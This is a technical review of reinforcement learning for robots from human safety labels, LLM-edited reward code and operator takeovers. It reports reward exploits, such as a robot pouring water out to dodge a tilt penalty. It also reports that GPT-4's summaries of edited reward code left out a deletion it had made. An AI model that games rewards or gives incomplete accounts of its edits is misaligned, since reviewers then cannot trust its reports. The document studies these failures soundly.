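The comparison favours the known cost because its figures come from the best run, while those for RLSF are averages over six runs. Even so, RLSF reached roughly 80% or more of the known-cost return on 7 of 11 tasks. It also did better overall than two other methods that learned from safety feedback, although those received a label for every run. Neither kind of training fully met the limit of zero in the first three rows. The guarantee covers only policies that satisfy the learned limit, and training may not find one.

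The learned cost also transferred to a different robot body. The researchers trained it on the Point robot, using only readings about the surroundings, such as the distance to obstacles, and then used it without further labels to train a four-legged robot called Doggo. On the Circle task, Doggo had a return of 2.00 and was unsafe in 0.18% of steps with the transferred cost, compared with 2.69 and 0.63% with the true cost. On the Goal task, its return was 1.20 with the transferred cost and 1.45 with the true cost, and it stayed under the limit of 40 only with the transferred cost. Each result is an average over three training runs.

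A script gave all the labels using the true cost function, so it never missed a collision. On the hardest tasks, it labelled every state separately. The obstacles in Goal and Push are small and contact is brief, which makes it hard to identify the unsafe states in a long segment. In the driving tasks, an untrained policy was so unsafe that every long segment would have been labelled unsafe, leaving the network no safe examples. Labelling single states solves both problems but is unrealistic for people. The 7,892 runs reviewed in Point Goal each lasted 1,000 steps, so they required nearly 8 million labels. A person judging one state per second would need about 2,200 hours.

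### Too much caution and too little

Other researchers have since found RLSF to be much more cautious. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) retested it alongside a standard Bradley-Terry model and a modified version of that model. The standard model learned the cost from comparisons of runs and from safe or unsafe labels.

| Source of the cost function | Goal: return | Goal: cost (limit 20) | Button: return | Button: cost (limit 40) |
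|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known in advance | 23.5 | 20.7 | 9.0 | 38.3 |
| RLSF | 5.8 | 8.2 | −2.0 | 4.3 |
| Standard Bradley-Terry model | 24.3 | 27.0 | 9.0 | 50.8 |
| Modified Bradley-Terry model | 23.4 | 18.5 | 8.7 | 37.5 |

The RLSF robots stayed well under the limits but did little useful work. Li and colleagues attribute this to RLSF overestimating costs when it learns them from segments. That probably explains why the result differs from the original Goal result, which relied on single-state labels. The original researchers also found that performance on that task dropped sharply when they used longer segments.

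The standard Bradley-Terry model made the opposite error and allowed too much unsafe behaviour. It learns which runs are worse but not how much worse, and whether a policy stays within a limit on average cost depends on how large the worst costs are. Suppose nine runs each have a cost of 5, and a tenth, in which one collision leads to many more, has a cost of 200. The average is 24.5, above a limit of 20. If the model ranks the runs perfectly but gives the worst one a cost of 50, the average comes out at 9.5 and the policy is wrongly classed as safe.

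The modified model pushes the predicted cost of unsafe runs further above the limit, by a margin that adjusts during training. The margin grows when reviewers find more unsafe runs than the model predicted. This change brought both reward and cost close to the results obtained with a known cost, but the method assumes that reviewers make no mistakes.

### Finding the moment a run goes wrong

RLSF treats every step in an unsafe segment as equally unsafe. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) instead estimates, after each step, the chance that the run is still acceptable. A step's cost is the negative logarithm of the factor by which it changes that chance. If the chance is 0.9 until the cup tips over the laptop and then drops to 0.3, the tipping step has a cost of −ln(0.3/0.9), or about 1.10. Later steps that leave the chance at 0.3 have zero cost. The network adds up logarithms and caps the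 cost of each step, which prevents the numerical collapse that RLSF had to work around.

This method also doesn't require engineers to know the cost limit. They instead set the share of runs that should be acceptable, usually 90%. The method's average cost stayed under the hidden limit on all eight simulated tasks tested, while RLSF exceeded it on one. It earned more reward than RLSF on six tasks and needed fewer labelled runs on six. A script again supplied the labels, at checkpoints every 20 steps. When Low and colleagues randomly flipped up to 10% of the labels, costs stayed near or below the limit and reward fell slightly.

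They also ran a small test in which a human reviewer watched a simulated two-legged robot called HalfCheetah and marked each run in which it fell within 150 steps. In each of three repeats, each method learned from 100 labelled runs, with no task reward. The reviewer then judged 30 new runs per method without knowing which method had produced them. The robot stayed up in 20 runs with TraCeS and 15 with RLSF, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

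### Separate labels from human reviewers

Asking people about safety separately may help even without a cost function. For *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2025) showed reviewers pairs of segments of simulated cars crossing an intersection and making U-turns. Reviewers chose the segment in which the car did the task better and labelled each segment safe or unsafe. The method then trained the policy directly to favour the preferred behaviour and used a Lagrange multiplier to enforce agreement with the safety labels.

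Human evaluators judged 85% of the resulting behaviour safe, compared with 77% for a policy trained on a single overall preference per pair. A method that first learned separate reward and cost models reached only 63%, possibly because errors in those models build up over a long drive. The test was small, and the separate questions gave the algorithm more information about each pair, so the gain may not come from the separation alone.

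Reviewers also can't always separate the two judgments. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) argues that it is more realistic to treat preferences as an unknown mixture of several aims. Someone who dislikes a jerky lift may be thinking about spills, speed or both.

### Safety labels on physical robots

Researchers have used human safety labels on physical robots to guard a finished controller rather than to train one. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes a robot arm handling an open bag of candy. People labelled the camera images that showed a failure, and a classifier learned from these labels. A safety filter used the classifier to override movements that were about to cause a spill, including movements commanded by a person steering the arm.

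Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, applied a similar idea to a four-rotor drone. One of the researchers watched 100 simulated flights and stopped 52 of them, for instance when the drone passed too close above a table. The software treats states near those stopping points as suspect. It sets how near counts as suspect by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases to limit how often an alarm fails. On average, the alarm should miss at most 9.6% of unsafe flights if new flights resemble the reviewed ones. When the drone's planned path enters a suspect region, a backup controller steers it toward a recorded safe flight. In 30 flights with a physical drone, this avoided some of the behaviour the reviewer had flagged.

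Feldman and colleagues suggest using their safety score as a penalty in reinforcement learning but haven't tried it. In their simulations, with unsafe defined as a collision, the backup controller cut the crash rate from 52% to 14%. Forbidding the original controller to enter the suspect regions cut it only to 32%, because the drone took new paths and hit the corners of obstacles, where the earlier crashes provided little evidence of danger. A policy trained with a learned safety cost also changes its behaviour, so reviewers would need to keep labelling its new runs.

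## Rewriting reward code after a review

A reward function written as ordinary code is easier to check than a learned safety cost, which is a neural network. When the network penalises the wrong step, engineers can't find the fault by reading it. With reward code, a reviewer watches the robot and says what is wrong, a language model edits the program, and anyone who reads code can see which lines changed.

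A description in words also gives more information than a fail or a preference. From "The cup tips as it passes the laptop," the programmer learns both what went wrong and where. Reward code also runs quickly, which matters because simulators often run thousands of robots at once and need a reward for each at every step. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* that large learned reward models take a lot of computation to run at that scale.

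However, the code only tells a reader what earns reward. It doesn't tell them how the robot will go about earning it.

### The cycle of writing, training and editing

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for this approach, using simulated robots. Its software gives the language model GPT-4 a description of the task and the part of the simulator's code that lists what a program can measure, such as joint positions and speeds. GPT-4 writes 16 candidate reward programs, each with separate components, such as one for reaching the target and one for spinning too fast. The software trains a policy on every candidate that runs and selects the best using a written measure of task success.

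GPT-4 then receives the winning program and a report of how each reward component changed during training, and writes 16 new candidates. The search ends after five rounds. The report helps because it shows which components the policy improved. When the researchers gave GPT-4 only the success measure, average scores on one set of tasks fell by 28.6%.

Eureka's rewards outperformed ones written by experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. Eureka did even better when its search started from an expert's reward, even a poor one. Ma and colleagues suggest that designers usually know which quantities matter but are worse at combining them into a reward.

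This automatic version does not require anyone to watch the robot. A person can still choose the winning policy, replace the report with their own description of the policy's faults, or do both.

### An edit that creates a new exploit

Suppose the cup robot trains on this program:

```python
def reward(cup):
    return 1.0 if cup.at_target else 0.0
```

The robot hurries with the cup tilted, and a reviewer writes, "Don't tilt the cup while there's water in it." A language model might respond with this edit:

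```python
def reward(cup):
    r = 1.0 if cup.at_target else 0.0
    if cup.water > 0 and cup.tilt > 10:  # degrees
        r -= 0.02
    return r
```

The new lines are easy to read and do what the reviewer asked, but they also give the robot an incentive to pour the water away. The table assumes a discount factor of 0.99 and a robot that first tilts the cup at step 20.

| Behaviour | Arrival step | Steps tilted with water in the cup | Return before the edit | Return after the edit |
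|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurry with the cup tilted | 60 | 40 | 0.55 | 0.01 |
| Carry the cup level | 100 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Pour the water out, then hurry | 65 | 5 | 0.52 | 0.44 |

Before the edit, pouring the water out only wasted time. After it, the robot gets the most reward by emptying the cup early, perhaps over the laptop, because tilting an empty cup carries no penalty. Someone could easily miss this when reading the code but would see it at once in the next video.

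The reviewer might then ask for the delivery reward to depend on how much water is left. If `cup.water` is the fraction remaining, the model can change the first line to `r = cup.water if cup.at_target else 0.0`. Carrying the cup level now earns the most reward of the three. The reward still doesn't depend on the laptop, so the robot gets nothing extra for going around it.

### Describing the fault in words

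Ma and colleagues tested written human feedback on a simulated humanoid learning to run. GPT-4 wrote one reward function per round instead of 16, and a person's comments on the robot's behaviour replaced the automatic report.

At one stage the robot alternated its legs but kept its torso very low, which the person described as a duck walk. GPT-4 doubled the reward for an upright torso, rewarded height and penalised a low torso. The robot then hopped forward on one foot. GPT-4 penalised unequal use of the legs but also dropped the penalty for a low torso. The person noticed and asked for that penalty to be restored.

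The published programs show that the same edit also deleted the reward for height. The person didn't mention this, and the next version didn't restore it. GPT-4's summaries of the two later programs left out height without noting the deletion. Reviewers who rely on the model's summary can miss such deletions, so someone needs to compare each program with the previous one line by line.

The comments improved the result. Ma and colleagues showed 20 students videos of this robot and of the best one from the automatic search. A large majority preferred the robot trained with human comments, even though it ran slightly slower. This was a single dialogue about one task, so it shows that the approach can work but not how often it does.

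### Choosing between finished policies

Reviewers can also steer the edits without explaining their choices. In *ICPL*, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2024) had a language model write six reward programs per round and trained a policy on each. A person then watched videos of the six policies and chose the best and worst. The model received the programs for those two policies, a record of the programs' reward components during training, and a list of the changes between the best programs from earlier rounds. It then wrote six more programs.

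Choosing the best of six videos takes five comparisons, and choosing the worst of the remaining five takes four. So five rounds take 45 comparisons, and picking the overall winner takes another four, for a total of 49.

The table compares ICPL with the preference-learning algorithm PEBBLE and with a version in which the language model wrote 30 programs with no feedback. Each score is the best of five experiments, and higher is better.

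| Simulated robot | 30 programs, no feedback | ICPL, simulated choices | ICPL, human choices | PEBBLE, 15,000 simulated comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot | 9.4 | 12.0 | 11.1 | 8.5 |
| Humanoid | 8.3 | 9.2 | 8.4 | 6.2 |
| Shadow robot hand | 9.5 | 13.2 | 10.7 | 0.2 |
| Allegro robot hand | 23.9 | 25.0 | 24.1 | 0.3 |

ICPL beat PEBBLE with far fewer comparisons, but it had most of that advantage before anyone gave feedback. Its language model had access to the task description and the simulator's code, which PEBBLE lacked. Human choices added little on the humanoid and Allegro hand tasks, and scores varied a lot between runs.

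Human feedback helped more clearly when the goal was hard to measure. Yu and colleagues asked for a humanoid that jumps "like a real human". The robots often lifted one leg and pushed off with the other, which would satisfy a simple test of leaving the ground. In the first round, a volunteer passed over that behaviour and chose a robot that tried to jump with both legs but never left the floor. Later versions bent both legs, lowered the upper body and jumped. In a blind comparison, 17 of 20 other volunteers preferred the result to the best jump produced without feedback.

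An automatic measure of height would have ruled out the robot the volunteer chose in the first round. But video also has limits. The researchers left out a task in which a robotic dog follows random movement commands, because people couldn't tell from the videos whether it had obeyed.

### When the person changes the task

Eureka and ICPL refine a reward for a fixed goal, but people often change what they want once they see the robot move. *ROSETTA*, by Srivastava, Wang and colleagues, revises the reward after every comment, including comments that replace the goal.

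ROSETTA turns a person's comment into reward code in three steps. First, it interprets the comment using images of the robot's last attempt and the earlier comments. For example, one person asked whether the ball could start further back and then wrote, "no, get it to the center." ROSETTA has to recognise that "it" means the ball and that the earlier request still applies. Second, it plans the task as a series of stages to reward. Third, it writes the code.

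The coding model then uses questions to check its program for common errors, such as treating an object's centre as its edge. These checks produce several variants of the program. The software trains policies on up to three of them, and the reviewer chooses a favourite.

Srivastava and colleagues tested ROSETTA on simulated robot arms with 116 comments from hired reviewers, grouped into 35 sequences of two to four comments. In one sequence, the reviewer first asked the robot to push a ball as far right as possible, then to make it spin as it moved. By the fourth comment, the reviewer no longer cared where the ball went and wanted it to rotate in place. The robot did this by twisting its gripper on top of the ball.

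ROSETTA's policies had an average success rate of 87%, and after 86% of comments, reviewers were more satisfied with the new video than with the previous one. Neither figure measures how often the robot did what the reviewer wanted. ROSETTA writes its own test of success along with the reward, so a policy can score 100% on a test that doesn't measure what the comment asked for. Experts who compared the comments with the resulting code rated the match at about 78% on average. The satisfaction figure measures only improvement, and it applies to the variant that the reviewer had already picked as the best.

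Only 66% of the policies that reviewers chose had the highest success rate among the options. One reviewer asked the robot to push a ball to a spot beside a bin instead of lifting it, but the policies with high success rates lifted it anyway. The reviewer preferred a policy that pushed the ball weakly and never got it to the target, because pushing mattered more to them than the ball's final position. Software that selected policies by success rate would have discarded this one.

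ROSETTA did much better than Eureka and another code-writing method when a comment changed the task, and about the same when the comment asked for better execution of the same task. Each method had only one round to respond, although the other two were designed to use several.

Errors can pass from one reward program to the next. In one case, the code set the gripper's target 0.1 units too high above an apple. The robot happened to learn the task anyway, so nobody corrected the line. The next program kept it, and the resulting policy never succeeded. The robot repeatedly reached for the apple without going low enough to grasp it.

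The researchers also asked reviewers not to request certain behaviors, such as pausing above a ball and then continuing downward. The reward program had too little of the robot's history to determine whether it had already paused, and the best policies stopped above the ball and stayed there.

ROSETTA's policies, trained entirely in simulation, also worked on a physical arm that rearranged cubes. They succeeded in 72.5% of trials after the first comment and 80.0% after the second.

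### Letting a model watch the videos

The Reward Design Agent, from Lee and colleagues at Meta, also uses a model to do the reviewing. GPT-5 divides the written instruction into subtasks, writes several reward programs and watches videos of the policies trained on them. It scores each subtask as failed, partly done or done, and describes what went wrong. The program with the highest average score advances, and GPT-5 revises both the subtasks and the code.

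In one task, a humanoid had to stand behind a box and push it to a target. It leaned its torso against the box instead of using its hands. The subtask already asked for both hands on the back of the box. GPT-5 noticed the weak hand contact and reworded the subtask so that both hands had to stay in contact. It then added this line to the reward program:

```python
bilateral_contact = min(left_contact, right_contact)
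```

The program multiplied the reward for moving the box by this value, so the robot earned nothing for pushing with one hand or with its torso alone. By the second round, the robot was already moving the box to the target every time, but it scored only 0.30 out of 1 for following the instruction. That score later rose to 0.68. With the same model and computing budget, Eureka scored 0.28 because its robot threw or kicked the box.

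| Source of the reward | 12 tabletop tasks: success | 12 tabletop tasks: follows instruction | 4 humanoid tasks: success | 4 humanoid tasks: follows instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | Slightly above 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Reward Design Agent | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.70 |

Video analysis accounted for most of the improvement. In a test on two of the tasks, adding it to Eureka's cycle raised the instruction score from 0.35 to 0.82, and then dividing the task into subtasks raised the score only to 0.84. However, another language model, GPT-4.1, gave these scores, and people did not check them. If both models overlook the same faults, the scores will be too high.

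Replacing the human reviewer with a model makes frequent review practical. The model can examine several videos from every candidate and link what they show to particular components of the reward. But it can only compare the robot's behavior with the instruction it received, so it would not introduce a new preference, as ROSETTA's reviewer did on deciding they would rather see the ball spin in place. The model also had trouble when subtasks conflicted. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball discouraged the robot from trying to throw it.

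*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses human judgment only at the start. Coding agents (language models that write and run programs) use a few minutes of recorded successes and failures to produce a pass-or-fail reward program for a physical robot, and refine it in response to human assessment. The program then stays fixed while the agents improve the policy on their own.

Using a fixed program to judge success worked well for tasks with a clear physical result, such as putting a pin in a hole. The agents reached success rates of up to 99%, where a run counted as a success if the robot completed the task within eight tries. The program checked two camera views when the robot threaded a zip tie, to avoid false passes. But if the program passes the wrong behaviour, the agents will train the robot to do it more often, and there is no later human review to catch the mistake.

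### What each edit costs

Reward code takes seconds to edit, but testing an edit usually takes a full training run. One Eureka search trains up to 80 policies, and an ICPL search trains 30. The Reward Design Agent trained 20 policies for each tabletop task, with 50 million simulated steps per policy, or a billion steps per task. Using fewer candidates saves computing but makes the result worse. In the Reward Design Agent's tests on two tasks, cutting the candidates per round from eight to one lowered success from 1.0 to 0.2.

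A learned correction takes less training to update, because its network can learn from new verdicts while the same policy keeps training. Cao and colleagues trained their cube-lifting policy for 600,000 steps, including every update to the correction. The tasks and algorithms differ too much for an exact comparison, but a search that needs dozens of complete runs is clearly impractical on a physical robot.

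Code edits can save people's time. At three to five seconds each, the 15,000 comparisons in the PEBBLE test would take a person about 12 to 21 hours, while ICPL's 49 choices might take minutes. But ICPL's volunteers had to wait several hours between rounds for the new policies to train.

The Reward Design Agent can shorten training by starting each new policy from the best one in the previous round. Yu and colleagues suggest training a single policy continuously while its reward program changes, but they haven't tested this.

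## Treating a human takeover as the verdict

When a robot starts to tip a cup of water near a laptop, someone watching live can take the controls and prevent the damage, while a reviewer judging recordings sees the spill only after the water has reached the laptop. The takeover also provides training data. It records what a person did in that situation, and its timing suggests that the robot went wrong in the preceding seconds. Researchers have used this information to reweight the data, change the policy update or revise the reward.

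### Changing what the robot imitates

*Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2023) describes Sirius, which trains without a reward. Its policy learns by imitating recorded actions, and human takeovers determine how much weight each action gets in training.

An operator watches the robot work and steps in when it makes a mistake or is about to. The software then sorts the recorded steps into four classes, one of which holds the 15 robot actions before each takeover. Those actions last about two seconds, the operator's average reaction time. The weight of a step in class c is

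$$w(c) = \frac{P^*(c)}{P(c)}$$

where P(c) is the class's share of the recorded steps and P\*(c) is the share it should have in training. Sirius gives takeovers half of the training and the steps before them none. The table shows the result for a made-up set of 10,000 steps.

| Class | Steps | Recorded share | Share in training | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial human demonstrations | 2,000 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 |
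| Takeovers | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 5 |
| Last 15 actions before a takeover | 500 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Other robot actions | 6,500 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.46 |

A weight of zero stops the robot from imitating the tilt that led to the takeover, but doesn't teach it to avoid tilting.

After three rounds of work and retraining, Sirius had the highest success rate on two simulated tasks and two physical ones (inserting gears and packing a coffee pod). On the physical tasks it improved success by 27% over the best earlier method, which also gave takeovers extra weight but didn't single out the steps before them. Each physical test had 32 trials, and one operator supplied all the takeovers for a task.

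Liu and colleagues also tried turning takeovers into a reward. They assigned 0.25 to steps under human control, −0.25 to steps just before a takeover and 1 to task success, then trained a reinforcement learning algorithm on the same data, which did worse than Sirius. They point out that the operator had rescued every run, so the data contained no failures, which makes it hard to learn how much an action is worth.

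### Adding corrections to reinforcement learning

A robot that only imitates people has trouble becoming faster or more reliable than they are. HIL-SERL, described in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024), therefore keeps a task reward and uses takeovers as additional experience. The reward is 1 when a learned classifier labels the task complete from camera images, and 0 otherwise. Operators can collect the classifier's roughly 1,200 training examples in about five minutes.

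The algorithm is off-policy and has two replay buffers. One starts with 20 to 30 human demonstrations, and the other stores experience from training. Each batch draws equally from both. Takeovers go into both buffers, while the robot's own steps go only into the second, so training uses the corrections more often. A takeover changes the mix of data but not the reward, so the steps before it receive no penalty.

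The table gives results for five of the 12 physical tasks, with 100 trials per task. The imitation policies learned from the same number of runs and a similar number of takeovers.

| Task | Training time | Success, imitation | Success, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Pick up and insert a USB connector | 2.5 hours | 26% | 100% |
| Fit the top panel of a shelf | 1 hour | 35% | 100% |
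| Assemble a car dashboard | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
| Fit a timing belt | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |

HIL-SERL also reached 100% on the other seven tasks. Training took 21.5 hours in total for the ten tasks suited to takeovers. An operator supervised the training, but the paper doesn't give operator hours separately.

To test whether the takeovers mattered, the researchers replaced them with about ten times as many demonstrations. Success fell to 48% on the memory card task and to zero on the dashboard task. It stayed at 100% for flipping an object in a pan, a quick movement that is hard to correct partway through.

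Luo and colleagues warn against repeatedly taking over for long stretches that end in success, because the algorithm then overestimates how good the robot's situation is. If a person always rescues a tipping cup, for instance, the algorithm may start to treat tipping it as a step toward delivery.

### Preferring the person's action to the robot's

In OHP-RL, Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, treat each takeover as a comparison between two actions. The software stores the person's action along with the action that the policy proposed at the same moment. The task reward stays the same, but the policy update gains a term that training tries to minimise:

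$$\beta(s)\,\big(\lVert a - a_{\text{human}} \rVert - \lVert a - a_{\text{rejected}} \rVert\big)$$

Here a is the action the current policy would take. The term pulls it toward the person's action and away from the rejected one. The gate β(s), a number between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the pull and comes from a small network trained toward

$$\sigma\big(Q(s, a_{\text{human}}) - Q(s, a)\big)$$

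where σ is the sigmoid function, which converts any number into one between 0 and 1. If levelling the cup has an estimated value of 0.8 and the policy's action 0.2, the target is 0.65. If the policy later finds an action worth 0.9, the target falls to 0.48. With values between 0 and 1, it can never drop below 0.27, so an outdated correction loses influence but keeps some.

Human takeovers can teach a robot how to do a task as well as whether to finish it. In one task, the robot had to press a bell and got the same reward however it touched the bell. A policy trained without the preference term often moved in from the side, which could knock the bell over. With the term, the robot pressed from above.

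Mo and colleagues compared OHP-RL with five other methods on a Franka arm. One of them, SiLRI, from *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), combines reinforcement learning with some imitation of the takeovers. PVP uses takeovers to adjust its value estimates. HG-DAgger uses only imitation, and HACO learns from takeovers without the task reward.

| Method | Press bell | Push ball | Move sandbag |
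|---|---|---|---|
| OHP-RL | 100% | 70% | 68% |
| SiLRI | 100% | 46% | 66% |
| PVP, modified | 100% | 32% | 34% |
| HIL-SERL | 98% | 36% | 16% |
| HG-DAgger | 64% | 26% | 12% |
| HACO | 0% | 6% | 4% |

HIL-SERL did far worse on the ball and sandbag tasks than in its own researchers' tests, but those tests used different tasks and a rival team ran it this time, so neither set of results shows which method is better. The evidence for keeping a task reward is stronger. HACO did poorly throughout, and OHP-RL reached only 34% on the bell task when the researchers removed its ordinary reinforcement learning update.

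When takeovers moved the arm out of danger without bringing it closer to the goal, SiLRI's success on the sandbag task fell from 66% to 30%, and OHP-RL's from 68% to 52%. Takeovers that are only cautious therefore provide worse training data, although they harm OHP-RL's performance less.

### Estimating which actions helped

In RECAP, a method from the company Physical Intelligence, people also judge complete attempts, labeling each a success or a failure. A fixed formula turns the label into a reward of −1 for every step before the end, then 0 for success or a large penalty for failure. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, applied RECAP to a large vision-language-action model, a policy that takes camera images and written instructions and outputs movements.

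A second network, the value function V, learns from these attempts to predict the remaining reward. For a successful attempt, this is minus the number of steps left. The software then estimates the advantage of each action by looking 50 steps, or one second, ahead:

$$A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{t+49} r_k + V(o_{t+50}) - V(o_t)$$

Suppose the value function predicts that the cup robot needs 200 more steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 140. The advantage is −50 − 140 + 200 = 10, because the robot made 60 steps' worth of progress in 50. If the cup tips instead and the prediction rises to 400 steps, the advantage is −250.

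The software marks an action positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold, usually set so that about 40% of the robot's recent behaviour qualifies. The policy trains on all the data, good and bad, with the mark as an additional input. When deployed, it always receives the positive mark, so that it produces the better kind of action. Human corrections count as positive whatever their estimated advantage, on the assumption that experts correct well. Outcome labels therefore affect the policy through the value function, while corrections bypass it. The reward formula stays fixed throughout, and only the marks on the data change.

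Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on a two-armed robot that made espresso, folded laundry and assembled boxes. Compared with a policy fine-tuned only on demonstrations, RECAP more than doubled the number of successful runs per hour on espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. Success was above 90% on every task except varied laundry. The espresso training used 414 autonomous attempts and 429 with corrections. If each lasted 200 seconds, the time limit in the tests, an operator would have spent about 24 hours on the attempts with corrections.

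It's unclear how much the takeovers contributed. On T-shirts and shorts, the robot completed 50% more successful folds per hour after two rounds with no corrections. In another experiment, it learned to stop folding a shirt with the collar facing down and succeeded 97% of the time. According to the main text, it learned this without corrections, but the appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same experiment.

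The researchers consider takeovers useful for fixing large mistakes and showing the robot solutions it wouldn't find alone. They found takeovers less useful for details such as speed, and hard to provide once the robot worked almost as fast as the expert.

### Putting the takeover into the reward

*RLIF* (2023) derives its reward from the expert's decision to intervene and needs no task reward. It penalises the robot for being taken over, so the robot learns to avoid behaviour that prompts the expert to step in. The expert doesn't have to control the robot especially well, as long as they can recognise trouble.

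*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) seems to do the opposite. It keeps the task reward and adds a bonus to the steps under human control, to encourage the robot to explore what the person did. The danger is that the robot learns to provoke takeovers. With a bonus of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.99, ordinary Q-learning would pass up to 0.495 back to the action just before the takeover, which may be the action that tipped the cup.

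Q-OIL prevents this with two value estimates. The first learns only from the task reward, and the second adds the bonus for the current step but takes all future value from the first, so the bonus never spreads to earlier steps. The bonus has less effect on training as takeovers become rarer. In simulation and on physical robots, Q-OIL's success rates were 10–50% higher than those of competing methods.

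### Does a takeover show that the robot made a mistake?

Sirius and RLIF depend on the assumption that something went wrong shortly before the person stepped in. Teegavarapu and colleagues tested this with eight people who supervised a simulated arm in 24 training runs. The researchers first trained a strong policy on each task and used its value estimates to judge both the robot's actions and the people's.

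The robot's action at the moment of a takeover was, on average, hardly worse than its actions at other times. People instead stepped in after a longer period without progress, when the estimated value had levelled off or fallen. The study therefore supports blaming a stretch of behaviour, but gives little reason to blame the last action.

The corrections were also worse than the human demonstrations for the same task. Sometimes they simply followed a different plan, such as grasping an object from the left when the policy was learning to grasp it from the right. This is a problem for RECAP, which marks every correction positive, and for Sirius, which makes corrections half of the training data.

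Late takeovers make it harder to find the mistake. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026), many participants waited until the end of the task to correct the robot. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026), operators missed a problem, waited to see whether the robot would recover, or stepped in too late to prevent a crash. If a poor grip tips the cup ten seconds later, Sirius discards the final two seconds and still imitates the grip.

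People also intervene when nothing dangerous is happening. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) found that novices mostly waited for clear signs, such as the robot stopping. One experienced operator gave the robot time to explore and then took over because its route was inefficient. Some participants used timing rules.

The absence of a takeover is even harder to interpret. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* instructs operators not to intervene when the robot goes badly off course, and to let it explore until time runs out. It also has them take over for all of the first three to five attempts, before the robot has done anything wrong. Software that treated every takeover as a fault and the absence of one as approval would misread both cases.

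Zhu and colleagues try to correct for delay by asking operators afterward how tolerant they were at each takeover. Their method learns a cost function by comparing segments that ended in a takeover with segments that didn't. It uses a pair only if the operator was at least as tolerant during the segment that ended in a takeover as during the other. This keeps the method from ranking a segment that a distracted operator let pass above one that an attentive operator interrupted. The method reduced crashes, but only in simulation, and it depends on operators judging their own attention correctly.

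*PACER* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lets the robot finish its attempt at approaching a component on a computer motherboard. The operator then labels the outcome, for example as a success, a near miss or the wrong target, so the method doesn't have to guess it from the timing of a takeover. After a suitable failure, the operator also steers the arm from where it stopped. Training gives failed attempts no weight, and it weights successes, near misses and corrections partly by how much progress they made toward the target. The policy learns by imitation, so the reward plays no part.

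PACER brought the arm to a position from which other software could continue in 87 of 100 physical trials, compared with 54 for ordinary fine-tuning. A simpler weighting based on fixed geometry reached 79, so much of the gain didn't require PACER's full set of evidence. PACER also gives up the main advantage of a takeover, because the operator must let the robot fail first. That may be acceptable when the robot misses a motherboard component, but not when it is holding a cup above a laptop.

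### Watching live or reviewing recordings

Live supervision takes more of a person's time than reviewing recordings. Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots with 700 comparisons, which would take a person less than an hour. HIL-SERL's operator supervised for about two hours per task on average, though the tasks were physical and often harder. Reviewers of recordings can judge a small sample, replay an unclear moment and ask a colleague. An operator has to follow the whole run at the robot's pace and know how to steer it. In the user study for *MILE* (2025), which predicts when people will intervene, the intervention rate was around 30–40%.

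Only live supervision can stop an accident, but people react too slowly to stop some of them. With the average reaction time of two seconds in Sirius, an operator could stop an arm drifting toward the laptop, but a cup that slipped from the gripper would land before the operator reacted. HIL-SERL relies on a low-level controller to keep contact forces safe during exploration. It also did not use takeovers when the robot knocked a block from a Jenga tower with a whip, because the movement was too fast for live corrections to be practical.

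Some systems let the robot ask for help, which reduces the need for constant attention. Wan and colleagues describe ThriftyDAgger, which hands control to a person when a situation is unfamiliar or likely to end in failure, while keeping requests within a set limit. Sirius-Fleet extends the idea to several robots, using a model that predicts failures. One person can then supervise more robots, but nobody may be watching if the model fails to predict that the cup is about to tip.

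## Handing the judging to a model and auditing the model

A person who supervises a robot in order to take over when needed has to watch every attempt. In *CriticHack*, Luo and colleagues needed 5,040 simulated attempts for each training run on their drawer task. If each attempt lasted 20 seconds, a person would need 28 hours to watch them all. A learned judge can score every attempt from video, so people can spend their time producing the verdicts that train the judge and checking where it goes wrong.

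A reward model fitted to people's comparisons is a judge of this kind, but it usually covers only one task. Newer judges take both the written instruction and the video as input, so they can score tasks for which nobody has collected labels.

### From a drawn curve to a reward at every step

Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues at DeepMind developed reward sketching, an early way to score every moment of a robot video with little human effort, in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (2019). A person moves through the video and draws a curve between 0 and 1 showing how close the robot is to finishing the task. One person can label hundreds of frames a minute this way.

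People drew curves of different heights for similar behaviour, but they largely agreed on which moments of a run were better than others. The researchers therefore trained a network to match the order of the frames, not the height of the curve. If the curve is more than 0.2 higher at frame y than at frame x, the loss is

$$\max\big(0,\; r(x) - r(y) + 0.1\big)$$

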